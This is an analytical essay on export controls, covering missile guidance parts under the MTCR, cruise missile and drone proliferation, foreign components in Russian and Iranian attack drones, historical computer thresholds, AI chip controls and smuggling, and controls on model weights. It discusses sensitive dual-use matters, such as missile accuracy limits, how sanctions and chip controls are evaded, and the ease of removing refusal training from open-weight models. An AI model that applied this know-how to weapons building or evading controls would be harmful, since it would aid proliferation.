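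The result holds only if the satellite system covers the whole globe and the re-entry vehicle, which carries the warhead back through the atmosphere, can manoeuvre enough to correct its course. Global coverage now costs the user almost nothing, but re-entry vehicles remain in Category I, and building one that can manoeuvre at re-entry speeds is much harder than buying a receiver. Cheap navigation may therefore have made the re-entry vehicle, rather than the gyroscopes, the main limit on accuracy.

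An opponent can also jam satellite guidance signals or broadcast false ones, which would not affect an expensive inertial system. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, cites documents showing that GPS disruption worsened the performance of two American weapons, a guided artillery shell and a guided glide bomb. It also reports that Iranian forces disrupted satellite navigation for more than a thousand commercial ships in a single day in March 2026. High-quality inertial instruments are therefore still valuable when both sides in a war use jammers, and controls on them still serve a purpose.

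### What the lists control

Complete guidance sets accurate to within 3.33 per cent of the range remain in Category I. The instruments inside them fall under Category II. The controlled instruments listed in *Navigation Equipment* include gyroscopes whose drift is stable to within half a degree per hour, and accelerometers whose output stays within 0.25 per cent of a straight line. Instruments are exempt if they are exported inside a manned aircraft, satellite, vehicle or ship, or as spare parts for one.

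These limits cover only the best instruments, which made sense when a missile needed them. They leave out cheap instruments that perform worse, even though satellite correction may make these good enough for a cruise missile. The limits are also hard to check at a border. Accelerometers of very different quality may look identical, so inspectors then have to rely on the test documents. When the handbook chapter appeared, companies in 14 countries made gyroscopes of the controlled kind. These countries included China, Israel and North Korea, none of which belonged to the MTCR.

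Members also narrowed some of the rules. In 1987 the list covered flight control systems "usable in" missiles above the threshold, but by 2002 it covered only those "designed or modified for" them. Gormley complained that companies could therefore sell complete systems for flying aircraft without a pilot and not even need a case-by-case review. He wanted members to restore the 1987 wording. The catch-all rule members added in 2003 covers such a sale only if the authorities have warned the exporter about it.

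Broader wording would have affected a large civilian trade. Bolkcom pointed out that almost every modern car contains an accelerometer to trigger its airbags, and that aerospace products had made up almost a tenth of American goods exports over 35 years. As a missile part becomes an ordinary commercial product, a government has to choose between licensing a large number of harmless sales and missing some of the dangerous ones.

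Gormley gives several other reasons why the regime worked less well for cruise missiles than for ballistic ones. Members agreed less about the need to restrict them, and the exemptions for aircraft created loopholes. The range of a cruise missile is also hard to define, because it flies further at high altitude, where the air is thinner, than close to the ground. Manufacturers often advertised the lower figure. In 1998 France reported selling the United Arab Emirates a version of its Apache cruise missile, and argued that it fell outside the MTCR's limits. The United States disagreed, but the members could not agree on how to calculate range.

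### How far cruise missiles spread

Alberque and Wright report that only the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom had cruise missiles in 1987, and that 23 states and one non-state group had them by 2021. These figures must refer to land-attack missiles, since Argentina had used French anti-ship cruise missiles against the British navy in 1982. Bolkcom counted cruise missiles of every kind and found that 63 countries had them in 1992 and 81 in 2002. Eighteen of the 81 made their own, and another 22 seemed to have much of the industry needed to start making them.

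Over roughly the same period, the number of countries trying to build long-range ballistic missiles fell. The same regime covered both types of missile, so the contrast suggests that supplier controls work less well once the parts are cheap and have many civilian uses. But the controls on cruise missiles were also weaker from the start, and demand for the two types differed. Gormley thought cruise missiles had not yet spread widely in 2002 mainly because nobody had good defences against ballistic missiles, so countries had little need for an alternative. If he was right, better defences would have encouraged the spread of cruise missiles even if guidance had stayed expensive.

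The regime may have had more influence on the quality of cruise missiles. Bolkcom reported in 2002 that the best ones, with long range, high accuracy and small radar signatures, mostly belonged to the United States and friendly countries. Most countries of concern could get efficient turbofan engines or terrain-following navigation only by buying complete missiles. Less than twenty years later, Alberque and Wright wrote that many more countries had learned to make small turbofans and precision guidance, and that such capabilities were within reach of even Ansarullah, the Yemeni movement also known as the Houthis. However, Ansarullah has received missiles from Iran, so its arsenal is better evidence of what an outside supplier can pass on than of what an armed group can build.

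*Climbing the Ladder* (Early, Fahrenkopf and colleagues, 2022) studied missile quality using data on every land-attack cruise missile that national militaries deployed between 1991 and 2015. Countries that have such missiles are not a random sample, so the study used a selection model, which first estimates which countries acquire any and then, allowing for that, what makes some arsenals more sophisticated than others. MTCR members had more sophisticated missiles, as did countries that faced greater threats, had experience with related technologies, or were either highly democratic or highly authoritarian.

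This finding could mean that denial kept non-members behind, but there are at least two other possible explanations. Members trade missile technology with one another, so joining may have improved their arsenals without affecting those of non-members. Many members also had advanced aerospace industries before they joined, and the statistical controls may not fully account for this. To show that denial worked, a study would need to compare non-members that suppliers refused with similar non-members that could buy freely. The finding is still awkward for a regime meant to limit missiles, because its members went on to acquire better ones.

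Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017), in *Droning On*, found that a country's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it would obtain the most sophisticated drones. Cheap parts therefore help a country acquire simple weapons sooner than advanced ones.

### Commercial parts in Iranian and Russian drones

The best recent evidence on denying cheap parts comes from wreckage in Ukraine. Russia began using Iran's Shahed drones, which fly into their targets and explode, there in the autumn of 2022. Iran had by then been under various sanctions for decades. FlightGlobal reported that investigators from Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined the remains of three types of Iranian drone in Ukraine that November and found American-made parts. *Western Technology Found in Iran's 'Shahed' Drones*, by the Ukrainian anti-corruption group NAKO, also lists Japanese,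 Canadian and Swiss electronics.

Ordinary parts were enough to produce good navigation. Todd Humphreys, a navigation researcher at the University of Texas, said in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Experts Discuss Iranian Drone Capabilities* (2026) that Iran built the Shahed drone from "off-the-shelf parts", but that it had many of the capabilities of US military GPS equipment, including some resistance to jamming.

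Russia soon made the drones itself. According to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, a Russian delegation travelled to Iran to complete a $1.75 billion deal to produce them in Russia's Tatarstan region. In July 2023, less than a year after the first Shaheds appeared in Ukraine, investigators from Conflict Armament Research documented the remains of two Russian-made versions, called Geran-2s. Russia has a large aerospace industry, so a less experienced buyer would probably have taken longer. The investigators also identified an Iranian company that made two types of component for the drones, which suggests that Iran was replacing some imports with its own products.

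The MTCR's only absolute ban forbids members to export factories for Category I missiles. Iran is not a member, but the ban might not have stopped the deal even if it were. One early version of the drone carried a warhead of 118 pounds (54 kg), about a ninth of the payload that defines Category I. The ban therefore does not cover factories for small drones, even ones accurate enough to hit a power station.

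Parts from countries that impose sanctions on Russia have kept turning up since then:

- In February 2026 the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, identified hundreds of parts used in the Geran-2. Most came from companies based in the United States, China and Europe, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Geran-2 Drones Are Assembled Almost Entirely From Foreign-Made Parts*.
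- By August, Ukraine had counted 5,816 foreign parts in 202 Russian weapon systems, or about 29 per system, as reported in TechRadar's *Russia is racing to build eleven thousand strike drones this month*.
- In September, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner said that Russia's new jet-powered drones relied on Chinese, Taiwanese and American components, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Novel Russian jet-powered drones rely on Chinese, Taiwanese, U.S. components* (2026).
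- In October, Ukrainian intelligence reported finding an American-made sensor that reduces gyroscope drift in the jet-powered Geran-4, according to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine finds US-made navigation sensor inside Russia's new jet-powered drone*.

Many of these reports come from the Ukrainian government or Ukrainian media, which want stricter sanctions. A part from an American company may also have come from a factory outside the United States and passed through several dealers. But the findings agree with those of independent investigators, and the more detailed findings rest on physical evidence.

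InternetUA's *Американський слід у російських реактивних дронах* (2026) summarises the most thorough examination, which the Ukrainian publication Militarnyi described. A Ukrainian army engineer took apart the flight computer of a Geran-4 that had come down in the Poltava region. The analysts identified 105 electronic components. American companies had made at least 80 of them, and the computer contained no Russian components. One American manufacturer, together with a company it had bought, accounted for 61. AI chips also come mainly from a few companies, but this example shows that concentrated production does not by itself make a product controllable. Cheap parts sold in large numbers to many kinds of customers are much harder to track.

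The same drone carried a camera system that corrects its route by comparing the ground with stored images. Gormley described similar image matching as a barrier for most countries in 2002, when it was costly and under strict export controls. Russia's use of the method shows that a state under heavy sanctions can now put it in a drone that it expects to lose on its first flight. Russia is an established missile power, so this is not evidence that the method has spread to new countries.

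In November 2026, journalists from the Kyiv Independent, OCCRP and several European outlets reported that Russian attack drones shot down over Ukraine contained some American and European components made that same year, according to Mediapool's *В руски дронове, атакуващи Украйна, са открити наскоро произведени европейски и американски* (2026). These parts had therefore gone from a Western factory to a Russian one and then to the battlefield in less than eleven months. That time includes ordinary shipping and assembly, so the sanctions cannot have delayed these parts by more than a few months.

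The sanctions may still have raised Russia's costs. Someone had scraped the markings off many of the Geran-4's processors, which suggests suppliers were worried about investigators tracing them. The wreckage does not show what Russia paid, how many orders failed or how many more drones it could have built with free access to parts. The investigations also provide evidence about wartime sanctions on ordinary electronics, not about the MTCR, to which Russia belongs. They suggest that denying cheap, widely sold parts to a large state can make its weapons more expensive but will not keep it from building them.

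### Outside suppliers of armed drones

Countries that want armed drones can also buy them complete. In *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) studied which countries sought and obtained them between 1994 and 2019. Before 2011, democracies and non-democracies were about equally likely to get armed drones. After China began exporting them, non-democracies became significantly more likely to do so. They conclude that China had removed a supply obstacle that mattered more to non-democracies. Demand also mattered, since countries that wanted greater international status were more likely to pursue the drones. If China had refused to sell, some of its customers could probably have bought from another seller or built their own.

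CSIS argues that American restraint helped to create these suppliers. When the United States refused to sell drones because of the MTCR, buyers went elsewhere, which encouraged drone industries in Turkey, South Korea and Israel and gave China an opening. Ukraine was flying Turkish rather than American drones when Russia invaded in February 2022. China also places fewer conditions on how its customers use the weapons, so CSIS considers American restraint self-defeating even as a way of limiting proliferation. There is a similar dispute over whether refusing to sell AI chips to China strengthens Chinese chipmakers.

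During the Obama administration, the political scientist Sarah Kreps defended export restraint in *Preventing the Proliferation of Armed Drones*. She argued that the spread of armed drones was not inevitable, because an advanced one needs satellite communications and a complex control system that most countries could not build. Even Russia, France and Italy had struggled to build one. Kreps also thought that countries with armed drones would use force more readily, because they would not be risking pilots' lives. She therefore proposed bringing China, Israel and other exporters into a new regime for armed drones rather than competing with them for sales.

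Kreps recognised that the MTCR's thresholds were poorly suited to drones. The American manufacturer General Atomics had already designed a version of its Predator drone for the United Arab Emirates that stayed below the Category I limits. Kreps also foresaw that other exporters might not share America's interests. The new regime was never created, and China's sales continued.

Kreps was right that advanced drones are hard to build, but that difficulty kept fewer weapons from spreading than she expected. She described Russia as decades behind the United States in drone technology. When Russia ran short of drones during the war in Ukraine, it bought a much simpler design, the Shahed, from Iran, and TechRadar reported that by August 2026 it was aiming to build 11,000 strike drones in a month. The United States later reverse-engineered the Shahed too and used the resulting attack drone in its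 2026 war with Iran, according to CSIS's *Shahed-131 and 136*.

The claim that American restraint created the competition is also overstated. Gormley counted 40 countries that made drones of some kind in 2002, only 22 of which belonged to the MTCR, and Israel was among the established producers. American refusals may have helped some of these industries to grow, but they cannot have created most of them, because the industries existed years before the boom in armed drone exports. Turkey and South Korea are also MTCR members, so the obstacle was partly that American policy was stricter than that of some of its partners, and not the regime alone.

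American sales would also have replaced only some of China's. If China's entry mattered mainly to non-democracies, many of its customers were countries that Washington might have refused under any rules. Others, such as the United Arab Emirates, were close partners that wanted American drones. CSIS's case is stronger for these buyers, because refusing them gave the business to a rival without preventing the purchase. Refusing to sell is most likely to delay a buyer when no other seller offers a good enough alternative, and after 2011 buyers of armed drones had such an alternative.

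### How the United States loosened its drone rules

The United States responded to the competition by reinterpreting the MTCR three times.

| Date | Change in American practice | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Drones that cannot fly faster than 800 km/h move from Category I to Category II | Case-by-case review of slow drones, stricter rules for faster ones and missiles |
| January 2025 | Officials get more freedom to approve Category I exports, including missiles, to certain partners | Strong presumption of denial, no exports of production facilities |
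| September 2025 | Officials review certain drones under the same rules as fighter aircraft | MTCR rules for missiles |

According to Alberque and Wright, the United States first tried to get all members to agree to the 2020 change, then acted alone when they did not. The regime's consensus rule kept the written limits unchanged, but members no longer had a common policy because the most important one had stopped applying the limits in the same way. Nothing in the regime prevents other members from doing the same. Alberque and Wright expected such decisions to start a wider move away from the presumption of denial.

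CSIS thinks the changes have been too small and too slow. It says the State Department's non-proliferation offices, which wrote the detailed guidance in 2020, added delays and conditions. It also doubts that the January 2025 policy has had much practical effect. It wants a strong presumption of approval for close allies, including for missiles and help with building them, and strict controls on rivals.

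Under that proposal, the MTCR would restrict who may have the weapon rather than the weapon itself. This might strengthen American allies and win back customers from China, but every new factory abroad could also become a supplier. Relaxing the rules lets a government compete with outside suppliers but gives it no new way to restrain them.

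## Controls on computing power

Computers became cheap and common even faster than guidance parts did. Western governments tried to control computer exports long before AI chips existed, and they worked together on this during the Cold War. In the 1990s the United States also required licences to sell fast computers to countries such as China, and it had to keep raising the speed above which a licence was needed.

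### CoCom and the Soviet Union

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), the Western supplier regime of the Cold War, began in 1949 and lasted 45 years. Like the MTCR, it was not based on a treaty. Galeev and Sastry write in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that only the United States, of CoCom's 17 members, controlled re-exports, the resale of its goods from one foreign country to another. The early lists even covered typewriters, and companies in member states did not want to lose the Eastern Bloc as a market.

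The Soviet Union got hold of some of the technology anyway. Smugglers diverted semiconductor technology to it between 1977 and 1980, and American VAX computers in 1983. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold it computer-controlled machine tools that helped make its submarines quieter. The Norwegian authorities had listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and the Japanese authorities had registered them as older models that CoCom did not cover. These sales were the only case of evasion that provoked a strong American response.

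Galeev and Sastry still conclude that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", although they later call the results mixed. Their evidence suggests that CoCom was only one reason for the Soviet lag in computing. A truck factory, a military plant, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee might try to get the same IBM computer and bid up its price. A government that allocated smuggled computers so badly would probably have wasted some legally bought ones too, so the Soviet Union might have fallen behind even without the controls.

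They also consider China a harder target. Unlike the Soviet Union, it sells technology all over the world, controls rare earth minerals that chipmakers need, and has recruited specialists from ASML and TSMC.

### The rising computer thresholds

The United States set its limits in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. By 2002 companies could export computers freely to the first two tiers, which included most of the world. They needed a licence to sell computers above the MTOPS threshold to the third tier, which included China, India and Russia, and could sell almost nothing to the fourth, which included Iran and North Korea.

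| Announced | Threshold for countries such as China and Russia (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1993 (starting level) | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilian users |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military users, 12,300 for civilian users |
| February 2000 | 12,500 for military users, 20,000 for civilian users |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

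GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) describes this as a nearly thousandfold increase in eight years, or about 2.4-fold a year. Most of the changes came at the end of that period. According to *High Performance Computers* (2002), a Commerce Department report, a waiting period required by Congress kept the August 2000 limits from taking full effect until the next fiscal year. By January 2001 the government was already announcing their replacement.

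The government raised the thresholds because ordinary processors were reaching them. In *H200*, an essay critical of export controls, Lewis recalls a 1999 Apple advertisement that showed tanks surrounding a Mac, a joke about a desktop computer fast enough to count as a controlled supercomputer. An industry coalition requested the 2002 increase. The government justified it by saying that ten companies would soon be widely selling a server with 32 standard Intel processors, but GAO contacted the companies and found that only one was making such a server.

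Buyers could also link several smaller computers into a cluster. The State Department argued in 2002 that clusters had made fast computers impossible to control. A Defense Department analysis had concluded in 2001 that a cluster could not match a single fast machine, and GAO added that clusters were difficult to operate without the manufacturer's software. But GAO's *Export Controls*, an earlier review of the two increases in 2000, had criticised the government for ignoring clusters that already exceeded the new thresholds. The State Department was right in the longer run, since AI developers now train models on clusters of tens of thousands of chips.

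By 2002 the threshold no longer protected any particular military capability. The US nuclear weapons agency had concluded a year earlier that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers. The new threshold was 19 times as high, and computers below it met 98 per cent of the Defense Department's computing needs. Defence officials told GAO they had based the level on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on military uses.

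Officials refused few sales even above the threshold. The Commerce Department approved 15 of the 16 export licence applications it received in 2001 for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more. It also had a backlog of more than 700 checks on how buyers in China were using computers they had already received. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reports that companies exported computers to China and Russia without licences after the 1996 increase, including 17 illegally.

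The MTCR's members, by contrast, kept the limits of 1987. A fixed limit still covers the capability it was written for, but it also covers more ordinary products as costs fall. Raising the limit with the market keeps the number of licences manageable, but leaves the original capability uncontrolled. Countries also became less coordinated on the computer thresholds as these rose. The United States moved to 190,000 MTOPS on its own while the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on dual-use goods, were still using a limit of 28,000.

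### Why AI chips are easier to control

AI chips are harder to replace with ordinary products than the computers of the 1990s were. They depend on TSMC, ASML and the few companies that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. With so few suppliers, AI chips remain scarce.

The quantities needed also differ. The 240 gyroscopes that Iraq's supplier shipped to Jordan were enough for 80 missiles, but 240 chips would be far too few to train a frontier AI model. Epoch AI, in an analysis of the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, puts the price of Nvidia's B300 chip at roughly $40,000. At that price, 25,000 chips would cost $1 billion. They would also need a large building with its own power supply, which is hard to hide.

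A buyer can still get around a limit on individual chips by linking many weaker ones, but only if it can get enough of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 of the company's chips, while a comparable Nvidia system links 72.

### The rules since 2022

On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and the equipment to make them. The rule covered chips that both calculated and exchanged data with one another very quickly. Nvidia therefore made versions for China, such as the H800, that calculated about as fast as the originals but exchanged data more slowly. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits to cover these versions. From November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth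 memory to the controls.

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. It capped countries in a middle tier at roughly the computing power of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. Orders equivalent to up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards the cap. The rule also covered some model weights. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

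American policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times. Nvidia had designed another chip, the H20, to comply with the 2023 limits, and China imported almost $18 billion worth, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The United States began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for the more powerful H200 with case-by-case review. This resembles moving an item from the MTCR's Category I to Category II. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described mixed signals, because Congress was considering limits on remote access to chips in the same month.

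On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad. Exporters had reason to doubt this because the diffusion rule had moved the requirement into a worldwide licensing system that BIS was not enforcing. The guidance allowed data centres to keep using chips they already had.

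Chinese companies could also rent chips in other companies' data centres. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that caused alarm in Silicon Valley. Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's banned GB300 chips and using GB300s in Thailand, probably to train its models, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. In August a US agency was studying how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

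A rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains its main test in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s.

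Data centres that pool their work count as one. The rule also applies if a data centre buys chips to serve other customers and later switches to Chinese customers. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rule requires licences to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies. It also formally abolishes most of the diffusion rule.

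### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's, so China would have roughly 9 per cent of the world's total. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. It used court cases and press reports to estimate how many chips had left legitimate channels, adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. It also estimated sales inside China from the number of dealers and how much each sold, which gave about 700,000.

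Two alleged schemes make up almost 90 per cent of the reported diversion. One involves employees of the American server maker Supermicro, and the other involves the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch is most uncertain about the share of smuggling that is detected, which it assumes is between 10 and 80 per cent.

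Earlier estimates were similar. The American think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the ChinaTalk estimate started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method. Trade statistics are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

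Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch. If this markup at most doubles the cost of training, k is no higher than 2. With training costs falling 3.9-fold a year, the control then delays a buyer by about four to six months. The delay is longer for a buyer that needs more chips than smugglers can supply.

### Chinese chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of its output and Nvidia's.

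| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei therefore makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* made more generous assumptions about Huawei's production and reached a similar result, putting Huawei's computing power at 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Both comparisons use the chips' rated performance, and Epoch thinks Huawei's less mature software makes the real gap larger.

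Memory is the main limit on Huawei's production of AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Huawei's manufacturing partner SMIC could produce tens of millions of processors a year for these chips if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But a processor without enough memory is of little use for AI. Epoch expects about half of Huawei's 2026 chips to use slower memory instead of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another third depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.

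These stockpiles make it hard to judge the controls by Huawei's output so far. Huawei's leading chip in 2025 used processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, so its production partly reflected how many foreign parts Huawei had obtained rather than how well China could replace them. Epoch assumes that Huawei will use up the stockpile in 2026. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

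But Chinese memory production is growing. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory to rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. SMIC cannot easily close this second gap, because the United States and its allies restrict sales of the most advanced lithography machines. These restrictions resemble the MTCR's ban on exporting missile factories, and they seem to matter more here than the restrictions on finished chips.

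### Denying a capability or limiting frontier work

A government could use chip controls to keep a rival from reaching a fixed capability, such as building a model that can help design a pathogen. It could instead use them to limit how much frontier work the rival can do, including how many large models it trains, how many experiments it runs and how many copies of a model it uses at once.

DeepSeek's V3 model shows why the controls are weak for the first goal. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training V3 had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the training cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. A data centre just below the limit in the November 2026 rule could supply the same number of chip-hours in about five months. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year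 since V3's release, training an equally capable model there would now take about 17 days.

V3 was trained on Nvidia's H800, an American chip designed for sale in China, so it doesn't show what a Chinese company can do without American chips. It is also two years old, and more capable models need far more computing power. But the same calculation will eventually apply to them. If a model takes 100 times as many chip-hours as V3 did, and the number needed falls threefold each year, it will reach V3's original requirement in 4.2 years. If the number falls tenfold each year, it will take two years.

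The controls also don't apply to many other users. A private group outside the embargoed countries can legally rent a few hundred chips, even if it wants them for something dangerous. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs know-your-customer rules for cloud companies, or something similar, to enforce its existing policies and learn how companies evade them.

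The evidence for the second goal is stronger. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months, but expects to take a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the interval doubled and each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot's next model would be six months late and the one after it a year late. The delay would keep growing for as long as the shortage lasted, whereas a one-off price increase adds a fixed delay.

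This is a forecast, and it assumes a complete loss of access. Moonshot might find unlicensed chips, use more Chinese ones or make larger improvements with each release. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. The sources partly blame American companies' measures against distillation. Most of the delay built up before the new rule took effect, so the rule cannot explain it, but the rule could still push the release into 2027. Z.AI meanwhile released a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

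The Kimi K3 case also suggests that computing power limits frontier work. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot, one of China's leading developers, went to Thailand for American chips instead of relying on Huawei's. That would mean the controls failed to deny Moonshot the chips, but also that Moonshot could not easily replace them.

### Substitutes and the compute gap

Lewis argues that export controls mainly help create competitors. In Lewis's account, American limits on computers in the 1990s encouraged China to invest in its own chip industry, and restrictions on satellites led European companies to develop parts free of American controls. American encryption companies were losing ground to foreign ones until the government relaxed its rules in 1999. Lewis also cites Turkey's drones, but most drone industries existed before American refusals could have created them.

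Sales in China fit this argument. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* expected Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market to fall from 66 per cent in 2024 to about 8 per cent in the coming years, and domestic suppliers to cover about half of the high-end market in 2026. But the Chinese government is also pushing companies to buy domestic chips, and it restricted imports of the H20 after the United States had allowed them again. China built large solar and electric car industries without Western export bans to push it, so it would probably have supported its chipmakers anyway. The controls gave them a better-protected market sooner.

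Even if Huawei's market share grows until Chinese companies buy most of their chips from it, they may still have much less computing power than they would have had with free access to Nvidia's chips. The Council on Foreign Relations uses this gap to defend the controls, and the former US official Feith (2026) told the Senate that the controls help preserve America's technological, economic and security advantages. However, American policy accounts for only part of the gap, because China's own import restrictions also contribute to it.

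Some defenders also cite CoCom, but the comparison is mixed. CoCom coordinated the main producers. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* criticises the United States for acting alone in 2022 and for later treating controls as bargaining chips. It says governments used to adjust controls only when threats, technology or an adversary's behaviour changed. The 2002 computer threshold is a counterexample, because it followed a request from industry and GAO found little analysis of the security risks.

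The United States has more influence over AI chips than it had over computers in CoCom's time, because it also claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. This lets it restrict TSMC's sales without first getting every other government to agree. It works only as long as chipmakers need American technology. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, when Huawei plans to start stacking processors to make up for the lithography machines it cannot buy.

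## Controls on model weights

Controls on chips do little to stop an actor that obtains a finished model from using it, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing, however much the model cost to train. By contrast, a missile maker has to pay for metal, machining and testing for every engine, and a customer who wants more engines has to go back to the maker.

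A recipient of model weights still needs hardware to run them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is one example. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a single hard drive. To run the model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold them in the memory of its AI chips. Ten of Nvidia's B300 chips have just enough memory and would cost about $400,000, at roughly $40,000 each. An occasional user can rent the chips, but an actor that wants to run thousands of copies at once needs a data centre. Smaller models need much less hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models that fit on a consumer graphics chip match the performance of frontier models within a year.

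A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, repair the safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights.

While a model's weights stay private, an actor that wants the same capability has to train its own model, so the multiplier k in the delay formula may be in the hundreds. Once somebody publishes a copy, k drops to one for every actor. When Jordan seized half of Iraq's smuggled gyroscopes, Iraq could build fewer missiles, but seizing half the copies of a model would achieve nothing because the remaining copies can be duplicated.

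### Theft, open release and distillation

A thief who copies private weights gets the whole model without the developer's monitoring and filters, which run on the developer's servers. The thief does not get the training data, code or staff needed to build a better model, so the stolen one falls further behind the frontier over time. The thief also has a reason to keep the copy secret, because publishing it would give rivals the same advantage. Theft by a state may therefore spread a capability to only one more actor.

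Open release gives everyone the whole model. This benefits users, who can adapt the model, keep their data private and go on using it even if the developer changes course. But few safeguards survive open release. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI says that anyone with the weights can often reverse this training easily. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot tried another approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, and removed hacking material from its training data before publishing the weights. The model was still better at hacking than any other open-weight model AISI had tested by December 2026, though it might have been even more capable without the cuts.

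Distillation through ordinary access passes on only the abilities that show in the original model's answers. The recipient also needs a capable model to start from and the chips and engineers to train it, so distillation is useful to an AI company but of little use to a small group with a few rented chips. If the original developer closes the recipient's accounts, the recipient's model still keeps what it has already learned. If the recipient publishes its model's weights, part of the original model's ability becomes available to everyone.

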